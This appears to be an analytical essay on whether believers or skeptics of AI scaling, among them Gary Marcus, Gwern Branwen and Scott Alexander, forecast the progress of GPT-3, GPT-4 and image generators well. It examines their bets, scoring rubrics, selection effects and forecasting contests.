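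janus replied with some arithmetic. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and a single bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. So even if scale only makes existing abilities more reliable, it can turn a useless model into a useful one. nostalgebraist had not considered this argument before. By the time the draft went up, nostalgebraist had also added a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

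GPT-4's bar exam result is hard to reconcile with the forecast if being "smart" means doing a difficult task reliably. The forecast could still be right if "smart" means having an ability that smaller models show no trace of, because a faint trace is easy to find after the fact. The prediction that little would come of abstract reasoning did worse, since OpenAI built o3 by training a language model to reason.

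In late 2022, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, nostalgebraist made a forecast that was easier to check. *gpt-4 prediction* argued that for at least a year, businesses would use GPT-4 for the same sort of work as GPT-3, and in similar amounts, because nobody knew how to use such models well, not because GPT-4 would be weak. nostalgebraist refused to guess which abilities GPT-4 would have, regarding that as a form of gambling, but did propose a test of the prediction about use. Either that prediction or OpenAI's forecast of dramatic revenue growth would come true, and almost certainly not both. OpenAI was projecting $1 billion in revenue for 2024 and took in about $3.7 billion.

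### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (10 March 2022), Marcus rejected the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues as evidence of comprehension, because they measured how well a model predicts words. He also argued that they were observations, not laws of nature, and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He thought scaling might already be reaching diminishing returns, citing recent studies from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

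Marcus's alternative was to combine neural networks with symbols (explicit variables and rules). A program that contains the rule x = y + 2 gives the right answer for any y, while a neural network learns from examples and may fail when a new case is too unlike them. GPT-3's arithmetic fits this complaint because it got worse as the numbers got longer, which wouldn't happen to a program with a rule for addition. Marcus's own example was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. That result is evidence about the game-playing networks of 2021, not about larger language models.

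The warning about diminishing returns could be tested almost at once, because OpenAI was showing GPT-4 to Bill Gates by August 2022. GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, compared with 86% for GPT-3.5, and its MMLU score was 16 points higher. The results on truthfulness were closer to what Marcus had expected. OpenAI's technical report shows that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on a test of common misconceptions before any training on human feedback, and that most of the gain came from that training rather than from scale.

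Marcus has defended the essay repeatedly. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (Marcus, 2024), he went through it claim by claim and marked nearly everything "still true" or undecided. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", including GPT-4, but said the essay was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough. He said he would only update the examples and slightly soften the title, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them.

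In *Five ways in which the last 3 months … have vindicated "Deep learning is hitting a wall"*, Marcus (2025) conceded that there had been one more huge advance since his 2022 essay, but said he had been agnostic about how many more would come. He also counted newer reasoning models in his favour because they needed techniques beyond adding data and compute. In the 2022 essay, he had not anticipated how well systems like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work.

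The essay's text supports much of this defence. Marcus wrote that scaling was "perhaps already approaching" diminishing returns, and he never said that GPT-4 would be no better than GPT-3. But a reader in March 2022 who took the title as guidance about the next model would have been badly misled. If the essay is compatible with any number of further leaps, it did not forecast how far scaling would go.

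### Seven forecasts for GPT-4

Marcus (2022) made more predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before GPT-4's release. He had spoken to several people who had tried the model, and he expected it to amaze people and "totally eclipse ChatGPT". He then listed seven "dark predictions".

| Marcus's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
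| GPT-4 will make stupid errors that are hard to predict | Right |
| It will solve many items from old benchmarks but still reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world | Right on both counts |
| It will often invent facts, and its guardrails will be either too weak or too strong | Right, though it invented fewer than GPT-3.5 |
| Its output will not feed reliably into other programs | Mostly right for GPT-4; OpenAI later fixed the formatting |
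| It will not be general intelligence, and without aids will not beat Meta's Cicero program at Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or guide a versatile household robot | Right about general intelligence; nobody has shown GPT-4 doing the rest |
| Aligning such models with human values will remain unsolved | Right |
| Within a decade, AI research will shift from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques | Not due until the end of 2032 |

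OpenAI's technical report supports Marcus on errors and invented facts. In it, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 still "hallucinates" and makes reasoning errors, although the model scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's tests of factual accuracy. Psychological reasoning also improved, as Marcus had allowed it might. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* describes a new version of a classic puzzle, in which someone moves a file while Alice is away. GPT-4 and ChatGPT both answered correctly that Alice would look in the old folder, while a slightly earlier model, text-davinci-003, got it wrong. Passing one puzzle doesn't show that a model can follow a longer, messier story.

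The forecast about feeding other programs was the most specific of the seven. Companies did build products on GPT-4, but OpenAI reported in August 2024 that a 2023 version had followed complex output formats less than 40% of the time in its tests. A newer model scored 100% with a feature that uses explicit grammar rules to block any token that would break the format. The feature is a small example of the hybrid design Marcus had been recommending.

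Marcus deserves credit for this list, especially since he was writing against what he called "tremendous optimism" about GPT-4. But in nearly all the forecasts, he predicted that some flaw would remain without saying how common it would be. Someone who expected GPT-4 to pass the bar exam could have agreed with almost every one. When the model came out, Marcus called it "One more giant step for hype", and not necessarily one for science. He later published almost the same essay again as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, with "GPT-4" changed to "GPT-5" throughout and a few lines trimmed. He said he had been "right on the money" the first time. He could reuse the predictions so easily because they didn't depend on how much better the new model was.

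## The view that believers won a single bet

Some people accept that the believers were right about GPT-3 and GPT-4 but think this is weak evidence of good judgment. They argue that scaling was one of many bold ideas about how to build AI, and that we hear about the people who backed it because it worked. Unlike the skeptics' objection, this one would apply even if every model had improved exactly as the believers expected.

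### Selection among many ideas

Suppose twenty schools of thought each have their own theory of how to build highly capable AI, and each has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are wrong is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 88%. It is therefore very likely that members of at least one school will be able to say they were right when nearly everyone doubted them, even if no school knew more than any other.

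The result depends heavily on the number of schools and the chance given to each. With five schools instead of twenty, it falls to 41%, and with twenty schools at 2% each it is 33%. It also falls if the schools tend to fail together, for instance because they all need cheaper hardware. There is no obvious way to count the schools of the 2000s and 2010s, but there were certainly several.

Two of them met in a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong the following year. In a comment under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Zack M. Davis recalled that Hanson had expected programs to use CYC, a huge hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before they could use random human writing. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right design could produce human-level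 intelligence. Yudkowsky expected a small team to succeed through a few deep insights and very little computing power.

Yudkowsky had made bolder forecasts before that. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, recounts that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity to exist by 2010. In 2001 he thought his own small institute would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel said he had deliberately picked bad predictions, and Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first. Still, the predictions show that people in the rationalist community had also held the opposite view, that computing power hardly mattered.

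OpenAI also backed more than one idea. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called the field's years of training programs to play games "a misstep" that OpenAI shared. He worked there on a program to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, a project he now thinks came far too early. A program that presses keys at random hardly ever earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such programs on top of language models. If games had led to general AI, people might be praising OpenAI for foreseeing it. However, these projects weren't entirely separate bets, since Amodei says his 2017 memo applied the same scaling principle to games and robotics.

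Branwen also favoured other approaches, including automated architecture search, which uses computing power to find better network designs. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that all this work had turned out to be a waste of compute compared with just enlarging a standard model.

Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were just as varied. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 of them and found that the experts contradicted one another. When guesses vary this much, one may well be close to the truth by chance.

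Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme successes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a promising sign predict them often, so they are more likely to have predicted the one that happens.

Suppose that 5 out of 100 new technologies become huge. A careful forecaster predicts success for 4 of the 100 and is right about 2. A reckless one predicts success for 40 and is right about 4. Counting both wrong predictions and missed successes, the reckless forecaster makes 37 mistakes and the careful one makes 5, but the reckless one has twice as many hits. If there are equal numbers of both types, someone who called a particular success is twice as likely to be reckless as careful.

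Denrell and Fang derived their result from a formal model, and found that two laboratory experiments and the forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists were consistent with it. The economists had made many similar forecasts, so Denrell and Fang could compare hits with misses. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extended the warning to people who foresee a disruptive technology. Applying the result to scaling believers would require a record of their misses as well. The result is also about averages, and one correct prediction of a great success isn't enough to tell whether somebody had good reasons or guessed.

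Believers can reply that the schools never had equal chances. They named a mechanism early, and from January 2020 they could also point to a measured curve. There was no such curve for Hanson's database or Yudkowsky's small team. This is a good reply for anyone who chose scaling in 2020 or later because of that evidence. It works less well for Amodei, who in 2017 was generalizing from other fields. The success of the people with the most foresight is therefore the hardest to tell apart from luck, and how much one success should count depends on how likely an unskilled person was to make the same call.

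### Insiders' forecasts and self-driving cars

In late 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Many people in the industry had been promising several more years of scaling, and they quickly changed their story. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, took this as a reason to stop deferring to insiders' predictions about technology.

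They accepted that insiders see unreleased models, but since so many companies were close to the state of the art, they put this advantage at a few months at most. That is little help in forecasting three years ahead. They also gave little weight to technical expertise, because universities have just as much of it and extending a trend line doesn't require much. A technology's future also depends on business and society, and they thought neglecting these factors made engineers overconfident.

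Branwen's record offers some support for this last point, although Branwen was not an insider. Understanding the scaling curves did not help Branwen predict what ordinary people would like. In 2022 Branwen expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and its success pushed those companies to provide that access. Branwen later called this "the most important wrong prediction" in the essay, and added that nobody, inside or outside OpenAI, had realized how popular the chatbot would be.

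The estimate of a few months fits 2024 better than 2020, when no other company had a model of the same type close to GPT-3's size.

Narayanan and colleagues' main example of insiders' poor record is self-driving cars, which industry leaders were too optimistic about for most of a decade. General Motors paid $581 million for the self-driving company Cruise in 2016. Efrati (2018) reported in *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride* that Cruise's test cars in San Francisco were still repeatedly having accidents, or avoiding them only because a person grabbed the wheel. Companies were promising self-driving cars within a few years, but someone with direct knowledge of Cruise's technology thought wide use in major cities was probably a decade away. By 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying passengers in 11 US cities, so that private estimate has held up much better than the public promises.

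Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, had a similar experience with people in the field. According to *self driving car bets* (2023), he read about the subject for 10 to 20 hours and put the chance that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023 at 60%. Almost everyone he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three people who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. Because everyone he spoke to disagreed with him, he made about a dozen bets at even odds in 2016, and he lost them. He thought the impression of wild optimism about self-driving cars came mostly from company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk.

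These accounts support only part of Narayanan and colleagues' argument. The people closest to the technology seem to have known more than outsiders did, and what companies chose to say misled the public. Christiano's bets are also a warning about the believers' way of thinking. He had reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from a technology's current limits. Believers told skeptics much the same thing about language models. In hindsight he would have put the probability at 30% to 40%, though he thought 10% about as unreasonable as 60%.

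Narayanan and colleagues thought incentives were the most important reason to distrust insiders. Their example is Sutskever, who had reason to talk up scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money. By late 2024 he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, with much less capital than its rivals, and saying that the age of scaling was over. Both statements suited his business at the time. But larger models had begun to disappoint, which could also explain why he changed his mind, so his reversal doesn't show whether he was following incentives or evidence. Narayanan and colleagues suggested a systematic study of everything that prominent insiders had predicted over ten years. Without one, self-driving cars are a single example chosen by the critics.

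Believers respond to the point about incentives by saying that they took risks for their views before there was much to gain. An internal memo in 2017 raised no money from investors, and Branwen had no company to promote. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, adds that some of them staked their careers, which he calls "a really heavy personal bet". Matthews, a journalist, went to a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and wrote an article criticizing their preoccupation with AI. He now thinks he was wrong. Three people he met there went on to do influential work on AI, including Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic.

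The bet he describes was much broader than the scaling hypothesis. In 2015 nobody had invented the network design that GPT-2 uses, and these people shared the belief that AI might soon matter a great deal. The selection problem also applies to his examples, because he picked people who became prominent. Matthews, who now works for a foundation that funds AI safety, concedes that this kind of speculation has failed badly before. He mentions the Extropians, a 1990s online group that *a double feature on the extropians* describes as a major influence on today's online intellectual culture. Yudkowsky and Hanson both belonged to it.

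Matthews's better evidence is that people from the same circles have kept forecasting well. He reports that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford were very accurate about AI in 2025, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says the real figure is heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. Repeated success on new questions is the kind of evidence needed to answer the selection argument, but we would also need to know how many people in those circles forecast badly.

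### Falling loss and new abilities

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked whether the believers had made a claim that could have turned out wrong. They split the scaling hypothesis into a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is the scaling law for loss, which is easy to test because the curve might flatten or take another shape. But nobody would care much if it did, unless lower loss also brought new abilities.

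The strong version is that it does. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that this version can't be falsified in its current form, because its supporters say that new abilities appear suddenly and nobody can predict which ones or when. They call this "an empty check", because a believer can always say that the next model may have an ability this one lacks, and can count any unexpected ability as a success.

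They also doubt that we would recognize the abilities if they appeared. An apparent jump may depend on how researchers score a test, and a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists think the tests measure something general. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that language models' scores don't follow this pattern, so the IQ of 150 that some commentators gave GPT-4 is effectively meaningless.

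The idea behind Branwen's pretraining argument links the two versions. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that there is some evidence that models learn about the world behind the text. For example, researchers found that a language model could build an internal picture of an Othello board and use it to choose moves. But nobody can predict from this what a model ten times larger will be able to do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers write down in advance exactly which abilities they expect a model of a given size to have, and test these predictions with several kinds of scoring.

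This criticism is fair, but "not falsifiable" is too strong for most believers' forecast of broad improvement. If GPT-4 had scored 44% on MMLU, as GPT-3 did, and had done no better on other tests, believers would have found it very hard to keep claiming that scale brings new abilities. Judging them by that forecast, however, gives equal credit to someone who expected a model to pass the bar exam and someone who expected slightly better translations.

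Believers also point to the ridicule they faced, which would be odd if they had said nothing definite. Branwen recalls people scoffing at GPT-3 as a colossal waste. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people had thought the company was "batshit insane" when it announced in 2015 that it would work on human-level AI. That mockery was about the goal, years before OpenAI bet on large language models. The ridicule is good evidence that believers weren't just repeating the consensus, but people also mock cranks, and being mocked doesn't make a vague forecast more precise.

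It is also not enough to ask afterwards which side should have been less surprised. Davis argued, about the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, that if neither side predicted the specific event, each can explain why it fits their views almost as easily as they could defend those views before it happened.

Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive shows that someone can be right about scaling and still misjudge how soon it will lead to human-level AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander wrote that the report "nailed the scaling hypothesis" and predicted the AI boom. But its best-known forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s. Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022, and Alexander no longer considered the original forecast plausible.

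## Which claims on either side can be scored

A forecast is easy to score if a stranger could later tell whether it came true without asking the forecaster what it meant. That usually requires a date, a test, a passing threshold, and a judge both sides accept.

Scott Alexander's bet on image generators had all four. As he recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, in June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 some program would draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly, with ten tries at each and Branwen settling any dispute. The result depended on who judged the pictures. Three months into the bet, Alexander announced that he had won, based on his own view of pictures from Google's Imagen. Professional evaluators at a data-labelling company judged only one of the five scenes correct in the same pictures, and he withdrew the claim.

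*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, written by people who doubted that general AI was close, is a good model for setting thresholds. One of its tests requires a robot to wash dishes, unload a dishwasher and stack a cabinet without breaking anything, in less than 120% of the time a person takes. An observer with a stopwatch could check nearly all of that, but the robot must also do it "reliably", a term that needs a numerical definition.

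Even a carefully worded forecast can be hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits a January forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecast seemed clearly wrong in the summer, but the question seemed more ambiguous when it was time to score it.

A claim that captures the real disagreement may be too vague to test, and a more precise substitute may measure something neither side much cares about. Alexander and Marcus argued about this problem on and off for three years.

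### The exchange between Alexander and Marcus

In June 2022, Alexander described a cycle in AI debates. A company releases a model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks that it fails and says those tasks require true intelligence. A larger model then does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. As evidence, he tested a newer version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks the answers. He gave it four and a half points out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried questions similar to the GPT-2 prompts, to check that OpenAI had not just added Marcus's examples to the training text.

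In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that what mattered was whether the general kind of failure persisted, not whether particular sentences still triggered it. He added that companies kept their training data secret, so outsiders could not rule out that the companies had added known examples to it. His co-author Ernest Davis noted that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could find improvements but not cases where the newer model did worse.

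Davis's objection is serious. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time, at random, and fails 50 on the first try. If someone retests only those 50, it will get about 25 right, even though the model is no better. Davis went through the full set of questions from his and Marcus's 2020 article and found a much smaller improvement, and some answers got worse.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing, and tried to work out where they disagreed. He imagined a test containing every reasoning problem one could ask a person, on which GPT-2 scored 20% and GPT-3 scored 40%, and asked why some later GPT shouldn't score 100%. Marcus had not named any type of problem that such models would never solve. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old,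 who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He thought people, too, start with shallow pattern-matching and build up to something that works like logic, though he was close to 50-50 on this.

Alexander finished with five claims and a probability for each. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus agreed that a clearly better language model would appear before 2030. He called two other claims too vague, because a system with deep learning as just one of a dozen parts might still satisfy them. He accepted bets on the remaining two. He put the chance that general human-level AI would need a paradigm shift, or change of basic approach, at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. He put the chance that it would need explicit symbols at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%.

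Those four numbers are the clearest statement of the disagreement in anything the two men wrote. But the bets have no settlement date or judge, and nobody can settle them until most people agree that human-level AI exists.

Alexander's premature announcement that September led to an argument about how much five prompts could show. Marcus was mainly interested in compositionality, or how the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement, so that "astronaut rides horse" differs from "horse rides astronaut". In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) recommended the Winoground benchmark. It has 1,600 items and tests whether a model can match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants. People scored about 90%, while no model did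 much better than chance. Marcus also objected that Alexander had allowed ten tries per prompt and reported the best of the five models he tested.

Arithmetic supports the complaint about ten tries. A program that draws a scene correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and therefore a 77% chance of winning the bet by passing at least three of the five scenes. But Alexander didn't need the extra tries, because in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. The one-in-ten program would do that about once in 100,000 attempts.

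Alexander concluded from the win that every time people had said AI could never do something without "real understanding", it had gone on to do it through better pattern-matching. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that success on a few public prompts showed mastery of compositionality. He said he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because a company can always produce extra training data for a known problem. He then asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

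Alexander's generalization is hard to check because he didn't list what skeptics had said AI could never do. A task that AI still fails doesn't refute it, since a later model may succeed. For example, he reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. Any success by an AI will also seem to confirm his explanation, because he regards human understanding as deep pattern-matching too. His evidence does support the narrower conclusion that one model's failure is a poor guide to what the next will fail at. Vitor had written that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI, but GPT-4o drew the five scenes without being human-level.

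Marcus's worry about training data is reasonable, since the five prompts had been public for three years. It also applies to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post reporting that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that had exposed failures in GPT-3. Comparing results on new prompts of the same difficulty would test this worry. Marcus's stage prompt was new, but it was also much harder, with five figures in a fixed order and something strange about nearly all of them. GPT-4o succeeded when he asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which is closer to the original prompts. That is only one picture, but it suggests that memorized prompts were not the main reason Alexander won.

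Marcus was still right that five successes don't show mastery. But he never said how often a model must fail for the general problem to persist, just as he didn't in his forecasts for GPT-4.

### Nine claims

The table sorts some of the best-known claims by how much work a judge would have to do before scoring them.

| Claim | Can it be scored? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander: a program will draw three of five scenes by June 2025 | Yes | It has a date, test, threshold and judge |
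| LeCun: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | Yes | One model that reliably gets it right refutes the claim |
| Alexander: before 2030, a language model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning (66%) | After interpretation | He suggested beating a ten-year-old, but named no test |
| Believers after GPT-3: the curves have not bent | After interpretation | For loss, someone must set the range and the allowed error; for abilities, also choose a measure |
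| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | After interpretation | The judge must decide which ability, and how little progress counts as a wall |
| Marcus: failures of compositionality will be easy to find at the end of 2027 | After interpretation | "Easy" has no definition |
| Branwen: ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as networks grow | No | It names no behaviour, size or date |
| Skeptics: language models have no real understanding | No | The two sides accept no common test |
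| Marcus: he will admit error if GPT-10, built like GPT-3 but bigger, can follow whole novels and films | Not in practice | Developers no longer build models that way |

LeCun's claim can be scored without a date because he said "never". It could never be confirmed, but a single success would refute it. His mistake is therefore more informative than a vaguer skeptic's correct prediction.

The result for claims in the middle group can depend on how they are interpreted. Marcus gave more than one account of the wall. In June 2022 he identified it with the BIG-Bench tasks on which performance did not improve with model size, and in September he said he had meant compositionality more than anything else. If the claim was that the next language model would be little better, GPT-4 clearly refuted it. If the claim was about compositionality in pictures, Marcus was right about the programs of 2022,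 though they have since improved a lot without fully solving the problem. A fair judge would choose an interpretation before looking at the outcome, or score each one separately.

Marcus has supplied most of a threshold for scoring the 2027 prediction. He said that in 2025 he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen failures a teenager would notice. Someone could repeat that exercise, with the same time limit, when the date arrives.

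### Goalpost shifting

Believers often accuse skeptics of changing their standards. "How AI's critics end up serving the AIs," in *The Intrinsic Perspective*, compares such critics to people who rebuild their sandcastle further up the beach when the tide washes it away.

Dated statements make it possible to test the charge of shifting the goalposts. A person shifts the goalposts if they offer or accept a criterion for a claim and introduce a new one for the same claim only after a model meets the first. The same person must do both, so if one skeptic says chess requires intelligence and another says poetry does, neither has shifted the goalposts when a computer wins at chess.

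Correcting a bad test can look like changing the standard after a failed prediction. The correction is legitimate if the critic pointed out the flaw before the result, or if the flaw would have mattered whichever side had won. Leaked answers, for example, make a high score meaningless no matter who hoped for it.

Marcus did not change his standards on the image bet. He never accepted the five prompts as a test, and by September 2022 he had published both his objection to relying on particular examples and his preference for Winoground. He also says his standards are all in *Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book he wrote with Davis before they had heard of GPT-2.

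Marcus's treatment of the 2020 prompts is harder to defend. He cited GPT-2's failures as a reason to invest in other approaches, then turned to new prompts once GPT-3 could handle many of the old ones. This doesn't meet the definition either, because he had never said that success would change his mind. He also insists that he presented the failures as evidence, not proof. But if a wrong answer about cookies made scaling less plausible, a right answer from a larger model should have made it at least slightly more plausible.

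Believers have done something similar with the word "scaling". In 2022, Alexander expected a DALL-E-3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" to fix the flaws in OpenAI's image generator. When evaluators tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024, it drew only two of the bet's five scenes correctly. GPT-4o drew all five, but it wasn't just a larger DALL-E. OpenAI had made the language model produce the pictures itself instead of passing a description to a separate program. The bet's terms didn't mention size, so Alexander won fairly. But his win is much better evidence that image generators improved quickly than that size alone improved them.

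The same problem arises with language models. In a February 2025 discussion of *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, one participant agreed that scaling would run out at some point but said it "clearly hasn't yet". By then, much of the recent progress had come from reinforcement learning, as with o3. Someone who had always included reinforcement learning in "scaling" can count this as a success, and Amodei can make that case if his account of the 2017 memo is accurate. But someone who said in 2020 that more parameters and more text would be enough, and added reinforcement learning to the definition only after it worked, has changed the prediction after seeing the result.

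Marcus has the opposite difficulty in counting reasoning models as a point in his favour. His June 2022 example of what would count as a paradigm shift was a language model used as one part of a larger system, with a separate memory for symbolic statements. Reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning, don't clearly fit that description.

### The Arb rubric

Most forecasts from these years didn't include probabilities, so they can't be graded with the Brier score. Arb Research, a small consultancy, used an alternative in a 2022 study that Holden Karnofsky describes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict technology decades ahead. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they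 were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb searched 475 files of their non-fiction and graded hundreds of the predictions it found.

The grader first scores correctness. A prediction gets 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

| Difficulty | What people could have known at the time |
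|---|---|
| 1 | It was already common knowledge |
| 2 | Experts agreed on it |
| 3 | It was speculative but followed a trend |
| 4 | It went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed |
| 5 | It was prescient, with no trend to follow |

Multiplying correctness by difficulty gives a score from 0 to 10. Marcus's forecast that GPT-4 would make stupid errors might get 2 for correctness and 1 or 2 for difficulty, for a score of 2 or 4. A near miss on the hardest kind of prediction gets 5.

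The rubric therefore rewards boldness. Someone who makes only predictions of difficulty 5 and gets a quarter of them right, with the rest plainly wrong, averages 2.5. Someone who states only common knowledge and is always right averages 2. Unlike the Brier score, the rubric doesn't measure the forecaster's confidence, so it can't penalize overconfidence. It would be risky to judge people by this rubric alone when their critics suspect they made one lucky bold guess.

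Difficulty also depends on what the grader thinks people believed at the time. For GPT-3 and GPT-4 that is part of the dispute, since believers say they were defying the experts. One grader might give a forecast that extended the scaling curve a 3 because it followed a trend, while another might give it a 5 because they think almost nobody took the trend seriously. Hindsight also makes grading harder. Arb's Gavin Leech recalls often smirking at an old prediction and then realizing that it had come true under a different name.

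Deciding whether a prediction was correct also takes judgment. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) applies the rubric to a scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a scaling believer who later worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The grader compared this with a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many, until a reader pointed out another trained with 3 × 10²⁵.

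In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tried using AI models to make such grading cheaper. On an article by Asimov, the model gave the same correctness score as Arb for seven of the ten predictions that both picked out. Spicer didn't try to automate the difficulty scores, which he expected to be trickier.

Nobody appears to have published an Arb-style grading of a skeptic. One commenter on the post *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* said he could name Marcus, but only because he disagreed with him and expected him to look bad. He preferred choosing forecasters more or less at random from people not famous for their predictions.

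*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is the nearest thing to a scored record of a skeptic's claims. Claude and ChatGPT checked 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's Substack posts against the evidence available in March 2026. Among the claims they could check, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best on specific technical criticisms. But the posts begin in May 2022, so the dataset leaves out his essays on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the original "wall" article. Comparing his record with Kokotajlo's would also require someone to grade how difficult Marcus's claims were.

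## Forecasting contests and expert surveys

Organizers of forecasting contests set the question, the date and the scoring rule before anyone answers, which avoids most of the problems of grading essays and blog posts. Several contests and surveys between 2016 and 2022 collected dated predictions about AI from large groups. None sampled "Bay Area believers" as a group, so the results don't directly compare believers with skeptics, but they do show how much the progress surprised professional forecasters and AI researchers.

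### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group helped create MATH and MMLU, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each benchmark and date. The prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark.

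For June 2022, the contestants expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper note in Planned Obsolescence that the contestants had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The contestants' forecasts for image and video recognition were closer. Recognition of actions in video improved somewhat faster than they expected, and classification of deliberately altered pictures improved somewhat more slowly. They therefore didn't underestimate progress on every test, and their two big misses were on tests for language models.

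The size of the MATH error is partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with further training on mathematical text, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. If Google had waited one more day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the contestants would have been too optimistic. But they had not expected a model to pass 50% until 2025, so their forecast for that milestone was still about three years too late.

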